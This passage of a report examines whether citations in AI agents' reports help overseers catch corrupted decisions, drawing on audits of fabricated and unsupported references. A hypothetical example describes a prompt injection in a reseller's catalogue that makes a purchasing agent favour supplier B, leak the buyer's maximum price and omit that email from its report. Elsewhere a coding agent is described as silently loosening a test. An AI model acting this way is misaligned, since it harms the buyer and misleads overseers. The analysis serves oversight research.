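# Whether citations in AI agents' reasoning help overseers detect corrupted decisions

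## What a cited reasoning trace is, and how it is supposed to expose a corrupted decision

An AI agent is an AI system that searches, uses tools and takes steps towards a goal, then reports a conclusion or carries out an action. Many agents also give a written account of how they reached the result, with links to web pages or documents. Companies that sell such agents present the account and links as a way for people to check the work. The links may let a reader test a conclusion, but they may also do little more than make a bad one look well founded.

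### Agents and overseers

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". It borrows a description from two EU bodies, which describe an agent as a system that performs sequences of actions across connected tools and data sources, with little human involvement between steps. The important difference from earlier generative AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), is that agents act, with direct effects on other systems. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a supplier, someone else still has to make the purchase, whereas an agent with access to the ordering system can place the order itself.

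The overseer is the person, or the AI system acting in a person's place, who decides whether to accept an agent's output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that systems the AI Act classes as high-risk be designed so that the people assigned to oversee them can notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and override it. It also includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice and neglect other evidence.

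An overseer could in principle watch every step an agent takes, but this is impractical for long runs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence about a single choice is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. In one example, a coding agent replaces a test for exact matches with a looser test for similar meaning, so the score measures something different, and the user never sees the change.

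So overseers mostly read a summary. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes two risks in this. A person who gets a short result may never learn which step was decisive, and the system that acted may also have written the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify the action.

Citations are meant to answer that worry by pointing to something outside the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced an agent that compiles reports from hundreds of online sources. OpenAI promised clear citations and a summary of the system's thinking with every output, so that users could easily verify the information. The company also admitted that the agent sometimes made up facts and might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, which are the cases where users would most need the citations.

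### Evidence, account and record

A link, a paragraph of reasoning and a list of visited pages can all look like the same kind of documentation, but they provide different information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace what agents do, distinguish between what happened during a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. They point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any evidence to support it.

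A citation offers evidence that a claim is true. Anyone can judge that evidence by comparing the cited page with the sentence that cites it, without knowing how the agent works. Citation support, which some researchers call citation correctness, means that the cited source contains what the sentence attributes to it.

The reasoning trace is the text an agent produces on the way to its answer, shown in full or as a summary. It is the agent's own account of how it reached the conclusion. Wang and colleagues stress that such a trace is model output, not an observation of the computation behind the answer: a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item it never mentions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the trace "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". Their experiment shows how easily anyone can produce such a narrative. They generated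 traces from a template, and one included a claim to have re-examined the evidence on a restaurant's prices and confirmed that it met the user's budget. A customer review in the same material showed that the restaurant did not meet the budget.

Often the overseer sees only a paraphrase of the agent's reasoning, or none of it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the company never returns its models' raw chain of thought (the step-by-step text a model writes before answering). Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI described a similar arrangement for deep research, in which a second model summarizes the first model's reasoning.

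The tool log records what the agent searched, opened, received and did. The software around the agent, called the harness, writes the log as events occur, so the log does not depend on the agent's willingness or ability to describe itself. Wang and colleagues grade the links in a record by whether the running software emitted them, a person or a model inferred them afterwards, or the agent simply declared them. They rate declared links as the weakest, and a citation that the agent generates is a declared link.

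A log can show that the agent opened a page before making a recommendation, but not that the page made any difference. Citation faithfulness means that the agent's statement depended on the source it cites, and establishing it takes a further test, such as running the agent again without the page. Some logs may also be open to tampering. Wang and colleagues found no mention of protection against it in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. Logs should become more common, because the AI Act's record-keeping rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category.

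### Supplier B

Suppose a manufacturer needs 5,000 pressure valves and asks a purchasing agent to choose a supplier. The agent searches the web, recommends supplier B over suppliers A and C, and cites three pages: a certifier's register for the claim that B's valves meet the safety standard, a trade magazine's survey for the claim that B delivers 97% of its orders on time, and B's price list. The purchasing manager is the overseer, and the agent places the order once she approves. Here are five ways this can go wrong.

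**The page does not exist.** The magazine never published a survey. A reference to a work or page that does not exist is called a fabricated citation.

**The cited page exists but does not support the claim.** The survey is real, but the 97% figure is for supplier A.

**The agent attached the citation afterwards.** It settled on B early, say because B came first in the search results, and then looked for pages to support the choice. All three pages are genuine and say what the agent attributes to them. Attaching a plausible citation to a statement reached without it is called post-rationalization. The manager who opens the links finds no fault in them, but she doesn't learn why the agent chose B or whether a damning page about B would have changed the recommendation.

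A person working for B wrote the survey and put it where purchasing agents would find it. The agent relied on it and quoted it accurately. The survey is a **planted source**, a document written or altered so that an agent will find it and rely on it.

**An outsider hijacked the agent.** The agent opened a reseller's catalogue that contained hidden instructions for AI agents to recommend B and email the buyer's maximum price to B's sales office. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider puts text in material an agent reads to make the agent do what the outsider wants. The agent complied. Its report cites three genuine pages about B but not the catalogue, and it leaves out the email.

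A corrupted decision is a conclusion or action that is wrong or unwanted because someone manipulated what the agent read or what it reports. The planted survey and the hijacking fit that definition. A dead link, a misread table or a citation added afterwards may be an ordinary error. The manager would find it hard to tell manipulation from error, and she has the same report to work with in either case.

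### Six premises

The argument for citations is roughly that the manager doesn't need to trust the agent, because she can follow its links and check for herself. This protects her only if several separate conditions hold, and it helps to list each with the failures that testing it would catch.

| Premise | Failure that a test of it would catch | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The invented survey | Opening the link |
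| The source supports the claim | The misattributed 97%, and the invented survey as well | Reading the page against the sentence |
| The agent relied on the source | Citations attached afterwards; also the hijacking, if hidden text settled the choice | Re-running the agent with sources changed or removed |
| The source is honest | The planted survey | Finding out who wrote the page, and looking for independent evidence |
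| The overseer looks | None by itself, but every check she makes depends on it | Time and a reason to spend it |
| The overseer who looks judges well | None by itself, but every check she makes depends on it | Knowledge of the subject and enough evidence to judge |

One premise can hold while another fails. Engineers can design a system so that every cited source exists. Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, describes a feature that extracts quoted passages from documents a developer has supplied and guarantees that each citation is a valid pointer into those documents. This rules out the invented survey but not the planted one, which could be among the supplied documents. In February 2026, OpenAI added an option to restrict deep research to trusted websites, which helps exclude dishonest sources to the extent that the user has chosen the sites well and nobody has tampered with them.

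Checking the citations would not expose the hijacking. The manager can open all three links, confirm that the pages are real and support every sentence in the report, satisfy herself that the publishers are honest, and still approve an order from an agent that has given away her maximum price. Citations only support what is in the report, and the email is not in it. Testing whether the agent relied on the cited pages could show, at most, that something else determined its choice of supplier. To discover the email, she needs the tool log or some other record of what the agent did.

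The two premises about the overseer differ from the rest because their probabilities multiply. Suppose the manager opens the links in 30% of reports and, when one of those reports is flawed, spots the flaw 60% of the time. If she approves everything she does not check, she catches 18% of the flawed reports (0.3 × 0.6). Better citations could help her spot more flaws in the reports she checks without making her check more reports. They could even lead her to check fewer, if a page full of links makes her think somebody has already checked the report.

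### Catching more, or trusting more

Two numbers describe how well an overseer performs: the detection rate, which is the share of wrong or corrupted outputs she rejects, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs she rejects. Both come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about telling signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using this theory to study the oversight of AI. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, so an overseer with a detection rate of 50% overrelies on half of the bad outputs.

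Neither number means much alone, because a manager who rejects every recommendation has a perfect detection rate but also rejects the sound ones, so she never buys any valves. The invented figures below show how she handles 100 decisions, 20 corrupted and 80 sound.

| What the manager sees | Corrupted decisions rejected (of 20) | Sound decisions rejected (of 80) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct calls (of 100) |
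|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 10 | 16 | 50% | 20% | 74 |
| Citations that only add trust | 6 | 7 | 30% | 9% | 79 |
| Citations that only add suspicion | 14 | 30 | 70% | 38% | 64 |
| Citations that help her tell the two apart | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 88 |

With citations that only add trust, she accepts more of everything. She approves 73 sound decisions where she used to approve 64, and 14 corrupted ones where she used to approve 10. Her correct calls go up, from 74 to 79, simply because sound decisions outnumber corrupted ones four to one. A company that measured only accuracy would conclude that the citations had made oversight better, while four more corrupted orders went through. (Approving all 100 unread would score 80.)

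Signal detection theory separates the ability to discriminate from the general readiness to reject. The measure of discrimination is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(20%) is about −0.84. The manager's d′ is 0.84 without citations, 0.83 with the citations that add trust, and 0.84 with those that add suspicion. These two kinds of citation make her practically no better at telling a corrupted decision from a sound one. They only move the point at which she says no, which Chen and colleagues call the decision criterion. Her discrimination improves only in the last row, where d′ is 2.12.

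A shift in the criterion can still be useful. If a corrupted order would ruin the company and rejecting a sound one would waste an hour, the manager is right to be suspicious. But the company can get the same effect without citations by telling her to be stricter. False alarms also matter more when corruption is rarer than one in five. If 10 of 1,000 decisions are corrupted, then even at the good rates in the last row she stops 8 corrupted orders and 99 sound ones.

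Data from real decisions show why both rates matter. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, but also in 66% of the cases where it was right. Most of their apparent vigilance was therefore a general reluctance to change their minds. These figures cover only cases of disagreement, and they concern advice in general, not cited reports.

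People's reported trust in an answer doesn't establish whether they will accept it. A questionnaire can show that people feel more confident in an answer with links under it, but the manager may say that she distrusts the agent and still approve its orders because she doesn't have an hour to check them. People can also feel sure and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent, participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects. An experiment on whether citations help therefore has to give people sound and corrupted outputs, with and without the citations, and count how many of each they accept.

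## Whether the cited source exists

The premise that the cited source exists is the easiest of the six to test. The purchasing manager clicks the link to the trade magazine's survey or searches for its title, and within a minute or so she knows whether anything is there. It is harder to say what she should conclude if she finds nothing.

### Invented, dead and misdescribed sources

A fabricated citation is easy to confuse with a dead link, which leads to a page that once existed but has since moved or vanished. Dead links are common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared. A reference can also describe a real work incorrectly, for example by giving the wrong year or leaving out half the authors. *Comparative Evaluation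 of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a test of chatbots on a skin condition, classified a reference as inaccurate if the researchers could still identify the original publication, and as hallucinated if they could not.

A dead link or a wrong year delays the manager by a few minutes, but if the survey was invented, the 97% figure has no support and the agent never read the survey it described.

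### Why models invent references

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. References have a regular form (surnames, a year, a title, a journal), so a model can produce a convincing one whether or not the paper exists. For a famous paper, the likeliest words are usually right because the reference appears many times in the training text. For an obscure topic, the model may combine a real researcher's surname with a title made of the field's usual vocabulary, and nothing in the process checks the result against a catalogue. For this reason, Hosseini and Resnik (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, think made-up references are unlikely to go away completely.

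*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Naser audited 69,557 references in four academic fields, produced by ten commercially deployed models without search. He scored how well each reference's title, authors and year matched records in three bibliographic databases. Under his main threshold, the share of references that failed this check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

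The models invented papers outright less often than those headline rates suggest. More than half of the failures (58.3%) narrowly missed the threshold and were probably real papers with garbled details, while only 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. With a looser threshold, the range fell to 9.3–23.8%. Several of the ten models were also among their makers' smaller ones.

Some of Naser's other results fit the explanation that models invent references by predicting text. Failures were least common in research on language processing and AI (26.6%), which is plentiful online, and most common in structural engineering (50.1%), where much of the literature requires a subscription. References that a model gave in only one of three runs of the same prompt matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for references that came up at least twice. The models produced no references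 in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for them, but an agent that promises citations with every report is always being asked for them.

Search should help because it gives the model real pages to cite, but how much it helps depends on which part of the system writes the reference. If ordinary code attaches the address of a retrieved document, the model can't make one up. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from academic search tools built this way and concluded that they almost never invent sources. If the model writes the reference itself, it can still do so from memory. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool but one returned invented citations, and the tools included Perplexity, which is built around web search.

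In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and lead author of 931 real papers and asked for full bibliographic entries. The models searched in 97% of cases, yet only half of the entries were correct in every field. Most errors were omissions, and the models invented the contents of 1.8% of fields. Accuracy fell from 92.7% of fields for highly cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, which Rao and Callison-Burch attribute to heavy reliance on memory. Poor search engine indexing of the newest papers probably explains some of the drop too.

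### Links in agents' reports

The audit closest to the manager's situation is the one by Rao and colleagues. They took the answers of ten commercial systems to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and the other eight were models that searched once and answered. Rao and colleagues requested every link. If the server returned an error or did not respond, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They classed a broken link with a saved copy as stale and one without as hallucinated. Five of the ten systems give an idea of the spread:

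| System | Links tested | Broken | Broken, no saved copy | Broken, saved copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

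Google's agent averaged 113 links per report, so a typical report contained about 15 that did not work and had no record of ever having worked. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links per report, including one or two such links.

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents fabricate 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems. The agents' figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent fabricated a smaller share than the simpler systems' average. Rao and colleagues suspect that it may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect how it works to confirm this.

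The method also counts a real page as hallucinated if it has gone offline and is among the many that the Wayback Machine never saved. Rao and colleagues argue that the true rates are probably higher than their estimates, because other features of the method push the estimates down. The systems they tested date from 2025 and have since been replaced. The rates may also be easy to lower. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking their own links, the share of broken links fell below 1% for each model.

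### Expert readers and invented references

Scientific papers offer a natural test of whether informed readers notice when a cited source doesn't exist. Before publication, a paper goes through its authors and usually several reviewers and an editor, all of whom know the field and have reputations to protect.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host work that has usually not yet been peer reviewed, and from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical articles. Some titles always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure outlets, so the researchers used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming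 the trend held until December, they estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method estimates the total but doesn't identify which references are invented.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated that 78.8% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators. The moderators do not set out to audit reference lists, so some of the rest were presumably in papers rejected for other faults. The team then traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This sample leaves out preprints that journals rejected, some perhaps because of their references.

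Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published another audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), they found 4,046 fake citations in 2,810 papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

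The two audits produced very different totals. Topaz's team found about 4,000 fake references in just over three years of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Practical Neurology reports that Topaz's team excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which probably explains much of the gap because an invented paper would normally lack one. The team also checked how many of the flagged references were really fake, but not how many fakes they had missed. The growth is better established than the total, since both teams found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024. AI is the most obvious possible cause, and Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, but Topaz's team could not rule out other causes, such as businesses that sell fake papers.

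Invented references get past reviewers even at conferences where many reviewers study language models. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Software flagged suspicious references in 2,950 papers. Sakai and colleagues checked those by hand and confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a total they regard as a lower bound. About two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references, and the typical paper in the field lists 39. Sakai and colleagues point out that reviewers work under time pressure, often on unfamiliar topics, and that only someone who knows the cited work well is likely to notice an invented reference.

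Invented references do get past experts, but none of this evidence gives a detection rate for readers who are trying to find them. Nobody knows how many invented references authors and reviewers removed before publication, so the 295 conference papers could be what remained of 300 or of 3,000. There is also little sign that experts checked the references and were fooled. A title search would have exposed most of them, so most likely few people ran one. If so, we can learn from the audits whether overseers check references, but little about how well they judge the ones they check.

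Searching for a cited title may also become a less reliable way to check that the source exists. Once a published paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar can list that work as a separate entry, which appears to confirm that it exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries.

### Courts, publishers and arXiv

Unlike scientific papers, court filings are read by an opponent with a strong motive to check them. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief with case citations invented by ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading law firm, acknowledged that AI hallucinations had created errors in a court filing.

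Scientific publishers have been slower to act. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued in an accompanying commentary that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough if a paper has one or two such references and they are incidental to its findings.

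arXiv has taken the harder line. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output, and invented references count as such evidence. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, gave the reason in Research Information: "we can't trust anything in the paper". arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers, CERN Courier (2026) reports, and some suspended authors must later get their work through peer review before they can post it. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police the rule at scale. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and Gault (2026) reports that it now limits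 each researcher to two a month.

### What to conclude from a missing source

Dietterich and Topaz disagree about how far one invented reference discredits everything around it. For the manager, the answer depends on how often sound reports contain one. At the 3.5% rate for OpenAI's agent, and assuming for simplicity that links are invented independently of each other, a recommendation with three citations would include at least one invented link about 10% of the time (1 − 0.965³), and a report with 41 links would include one about 77% of the time. If the manager rejected every long report with an invented link, she would reject most long reports, including sound ones. An invented source is rare enough to be a serious warning in a short recommendation, or in a report from a system that tests its links before answering. She should look for an archived copy before treating a broken link as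 invented, because about two thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's agent had once led to real pages.

An invented survey is mostly a sign of carelessness. It suggests that the agent wrote from memory and that nobody checked the result, which is a good reason to distrust the report's other claims. It is weak evidence of manipulation, because a competent manipulator doesn't need to invent a source. Publishing a web page costs almost nothing, and someone working for supplier B who wants purchasing agents to quote a survey has to put it where the agents can find it, so a manager who clicks on the citation will find a real page.

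## Whether the source says what it is cited for

Once the purchasing manager knows that the trade magazine's survey exists, she still has to read it to check that it supports the agent's claim. Even if the link works and the title matches, the survey may give the 97% figure for supplier A.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers measure citation support in two ways. Citation precision is the share of a report's citations that support the sentence they accompany. Citation recall is the share of sentences in need of a source whose citations support them. Suppose the agent recommends supplier B in four sentences:

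| Sentence | Citation | What the page contains |
|---|---|---|
| B's valves meet the safety standard. | Certifier's register | An entry certifying B's valves |
| B delivers 97% of its orders on time. | Trade magazine's survey | A figure of 97% for supplier A |
| B charges €40 a valve, less than A or C. | B's price list | The €40 price, and nothing about A or C |
| B can deliver all 5,000 valves within six weeks. | None | – |

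The register supports the first sentence, the survey does not support the second, and the price list supports half of the third. If partial support does not count, one of the three citations supports its sentence (33% precision) and one of the four sentences is supported (25% recall). If it does count, precision rises to 67% and recall to 50%. The same four sentences can therefore score from 25% to 67%, depending on the measure and on whether partial support counts, even though everyone agrees about what the pages contain.

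An agent can also raise its precision by citing less. If it dropped the second and third citations, its precision would be 100%, but three of its four sentences would have no source. Precision indicates how often a link the manager follows will support the sentence it is attached to, and recall indicates how much of the report she can check by following links.

The basic test of a citation is whether the source supports the statement. In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues proposed a framework for judging this, called AIS ("attributable to identified sources"). Gao and colleagues automated a similar test the same year, using a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, according to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Gao's benchmark, ALCE, also introduced precision and recall at the level of single claims, according to *On-Device Deep Research at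 4B* (Chaganti, 2026). Most audits since then have used a language model as the judge, because a person takes a long time to check hundreds of sentences against hundreds of pages.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

In May 2026 a team at the accounting firm PwC published an audit that tests links, topics and facts separately. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. They drew 130 questions from two existing collections. Ordinary software split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to their citations and fetched the cited pages. Each pair of sentence and page then went through three tests:

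- **Link:** does the address return a readable page?
- **Relevance:** is the page about the same topic as the sentence? A language model decides.
- **Fact check:** does the page support the particular facts, numbers and dates in the sentence? A language model decides this too.

Eleven of the models were commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their links worked at least 94% of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but only 39% to 77% of their claims passed the fact check. Six of them show the pattern:

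| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Claim passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A manager who clicks on a link, sees an article about valve suppliers and returns to the report has carried out the first two tests, which check that the link works and that the page is on topic. GPT-5.4's citations would almost always pass both, but about half the time the page would not contain what the sentence attributes to it.

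Onweller and colleagues then varied how much research the agent could do. They set a limit on tool calls, which are single actions such as running a search or opening a page, and repeated the fact check at seven limits:

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

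Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that an agent that has collected more material is more likely to confuse which page contained what. If they are right, a long list of sources is poor evidence that an agent was careful, since the runs with the most research had the least reliable citations.

The samples behind these figures look small. At ten calls, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.3%, 92.3% and 74.4% on the three tests, which matches 36, 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. With so few citations, a ten-point difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's drop is too large for chance to explain. Claude's is smaller, but its score falls at five of the six steps, and chance alone would rarely produce such a steady decline. The main comparison may also cover fewer than 130 questions. The shares of questions on which models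 produced a usable report (83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, for example) cannot be fractions of 130, but they are consistent with 30 questions per model.

### What counts as a failed fact check

The fact check passes a claim if the cited page supports it or is consistent with it, and fails it if the page contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves it uncertain. This is a sensible standard for citation support, because a page that does not mention delivery times is no evidence about them. But Onweller and colleagues misleadingly call the result "factual accuracy". A true statement with the wrong link fails their test, so GPT-5.4's 48% does not mean that half of what it wrote was false.

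Other features of the method probably lower the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Some of those sentences may be the agent's own reasoning or background knowledge rather than claims from the cited page. If agents that search more also write longer passages between citations, this rule alone would produce some of the decline with search depth.

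The judge may also have seen only the top of each page when it checked facts. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They mention no such limit for the fact check, but their pseudocode passes the same page content to both tests. If the judge read only the first 5,000 characters, it would have failed every claim whose support came later, most often claims that cited long documents such as annual reports.

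The judge's accuracy is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report the rate of agreement or which model they used. These problems make the exact percentages less reliable, but the ranking of the three tests should hold because the gaps between relevance and fact check are mostly 20 points or more.

### Why other audits give different figures

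Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported much higher scores a year earlier in *DeepResearch Bench*, using a set of questions some of which Onweller and colleagues later reused. They collected reports from four commercial research agents in April and May 2025. The cited page supported between 78% (OpenAI) and 90% (Perplexity) of each agent's cited statements. For simpler systems that combine a model with a search tool, the share ranged from 39% for one of Perplexity's models to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

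The paper used a Gemini model as its judge. It reports that, on 100 pairs of statement and page, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 96% of the supported statements and 92% of the unsupported ones. Errors at those rates would turn a true score of 80% into a measured 78%, so they are not a serious problem here.

A more important difference is which statements each study counted. Du and colleagues used a model to pick out the statements that a report links to a URL and counted only those, so their measure is a form of precision. Onweller and colleagues also counted uncited sentences that came before a citation, which brings their measure closer to recall.

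*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters by giving both measures for the same reports. On 50 questions from *DeepResearch Bench*, AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia, had a citation precision of 88% and a citation recall of 65%.

In an extreme case, *DREAM* (2026) scored two open-source agents, which rarely tied claims to particular sources, at 4.8 and 1.0 out of 100 for citation integrity. One of them still had the best factual accuracy score of the three systems tested, so a reader would have had a relatively accurate report but almost no way to check it.

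*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, scores reports on 100 tasks using criteria that experts wrote for each task. About five criteria per task concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the right primary documents. A financial report might lose points for citing a news story about a company's accounts instead of the accounts themselves, even if the news story fully supports the claim. Weighted scores for citation quality ranged from 42% to 65%, and Perplexity's own agent came first. Overall scores varied by 17 to 27 points depending on the judge, although the order of the systems stayed largely the same.

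If the manager follows links from individual sentences, the figure that best fits her question is the 78–90% that Du and colleagues found, though the systems they tested date from spring 2025. If she wants to know how much of a report she could confirm from its own citations, she should expect a lower figure.

### Where in the system the errors arise

A research agent often consists of several models with different tasks. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, one component, the searcher, condenses the pages that a search returns. Another, the researcher, turns the condensed material into notes with citations, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the notes into the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, because each component receives only what the previous one passed on.

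They looked for the point at which a citation goes wrong by comparing each component's sentences with the material that this component had received. They sorted the errors into four types, which the valve story can illustrate:

- The orchestrator writes that B delivers 97% of orders on time, but its notes contain no such figure (a hallucination).
- The figure is in the notes, but the researcher gave no source for it.
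- The notes give a source, and the orchestrator leaves it out.
- The sentence draws on two sources, and the orchestrator cites only one.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this method to the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the *DeepResearch Bench* leaderboard, using 20 of the benchmark's questions. Citation recall was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. The automated verdict matched the human one for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the breakdowns below are approximate.

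Components that worked on one document at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 4% of the passages it copied from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences summarizing all the results of a search. Its researcher, which combines material from several pages, made errors in 71%. These results fit the decline that Onweller and colleagues found at greater search depths. Both suggest that agents lose track of sources when they merge them.

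Most of the errors in the final reports nevertheless began with the orchestrator (85% in AI-Q, 53% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit). In the first two systems the orchestrator had a fairly low error rate, but everything it writes ends up in the report, whereas many of the researcher's faulty notes go unused. The tracing method also inflates these shares somewhat. It works backwards from the final report and stops at the first component that made a mistake, so if the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a sentence, it attributes the error to the orchestrator.

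The type of error varied with the quality of the model. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q, and 99% in MS-Agent, were citation errors, in which the information was in the material but its source was missing or the citation was incomplete. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the internal numbers of the system's own notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attributed to a real source.

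To the manager, a muddled citation and an invented statistic look the same, because in both cases the cited page does not contain the sentence. If the tool log includes the text of every page the agent retrieved, she can search it for "97%". If the figure appears on another page, that means the agent attached the wrong link. If it appears nowhere in the log, that suggests the agent made it up.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator passages copied from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall from about 65% to 70%, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be partly chance.

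A related cause is that agents cite pages they have barely seen. Chaganti varied how much of each source a small model could read before writing. When the excerpt grew from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. The share was also 58% when Chaganti supplied the papers that human experts had cited on the question, so better sources did not make the model represent them more accurately.

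### Medical answers

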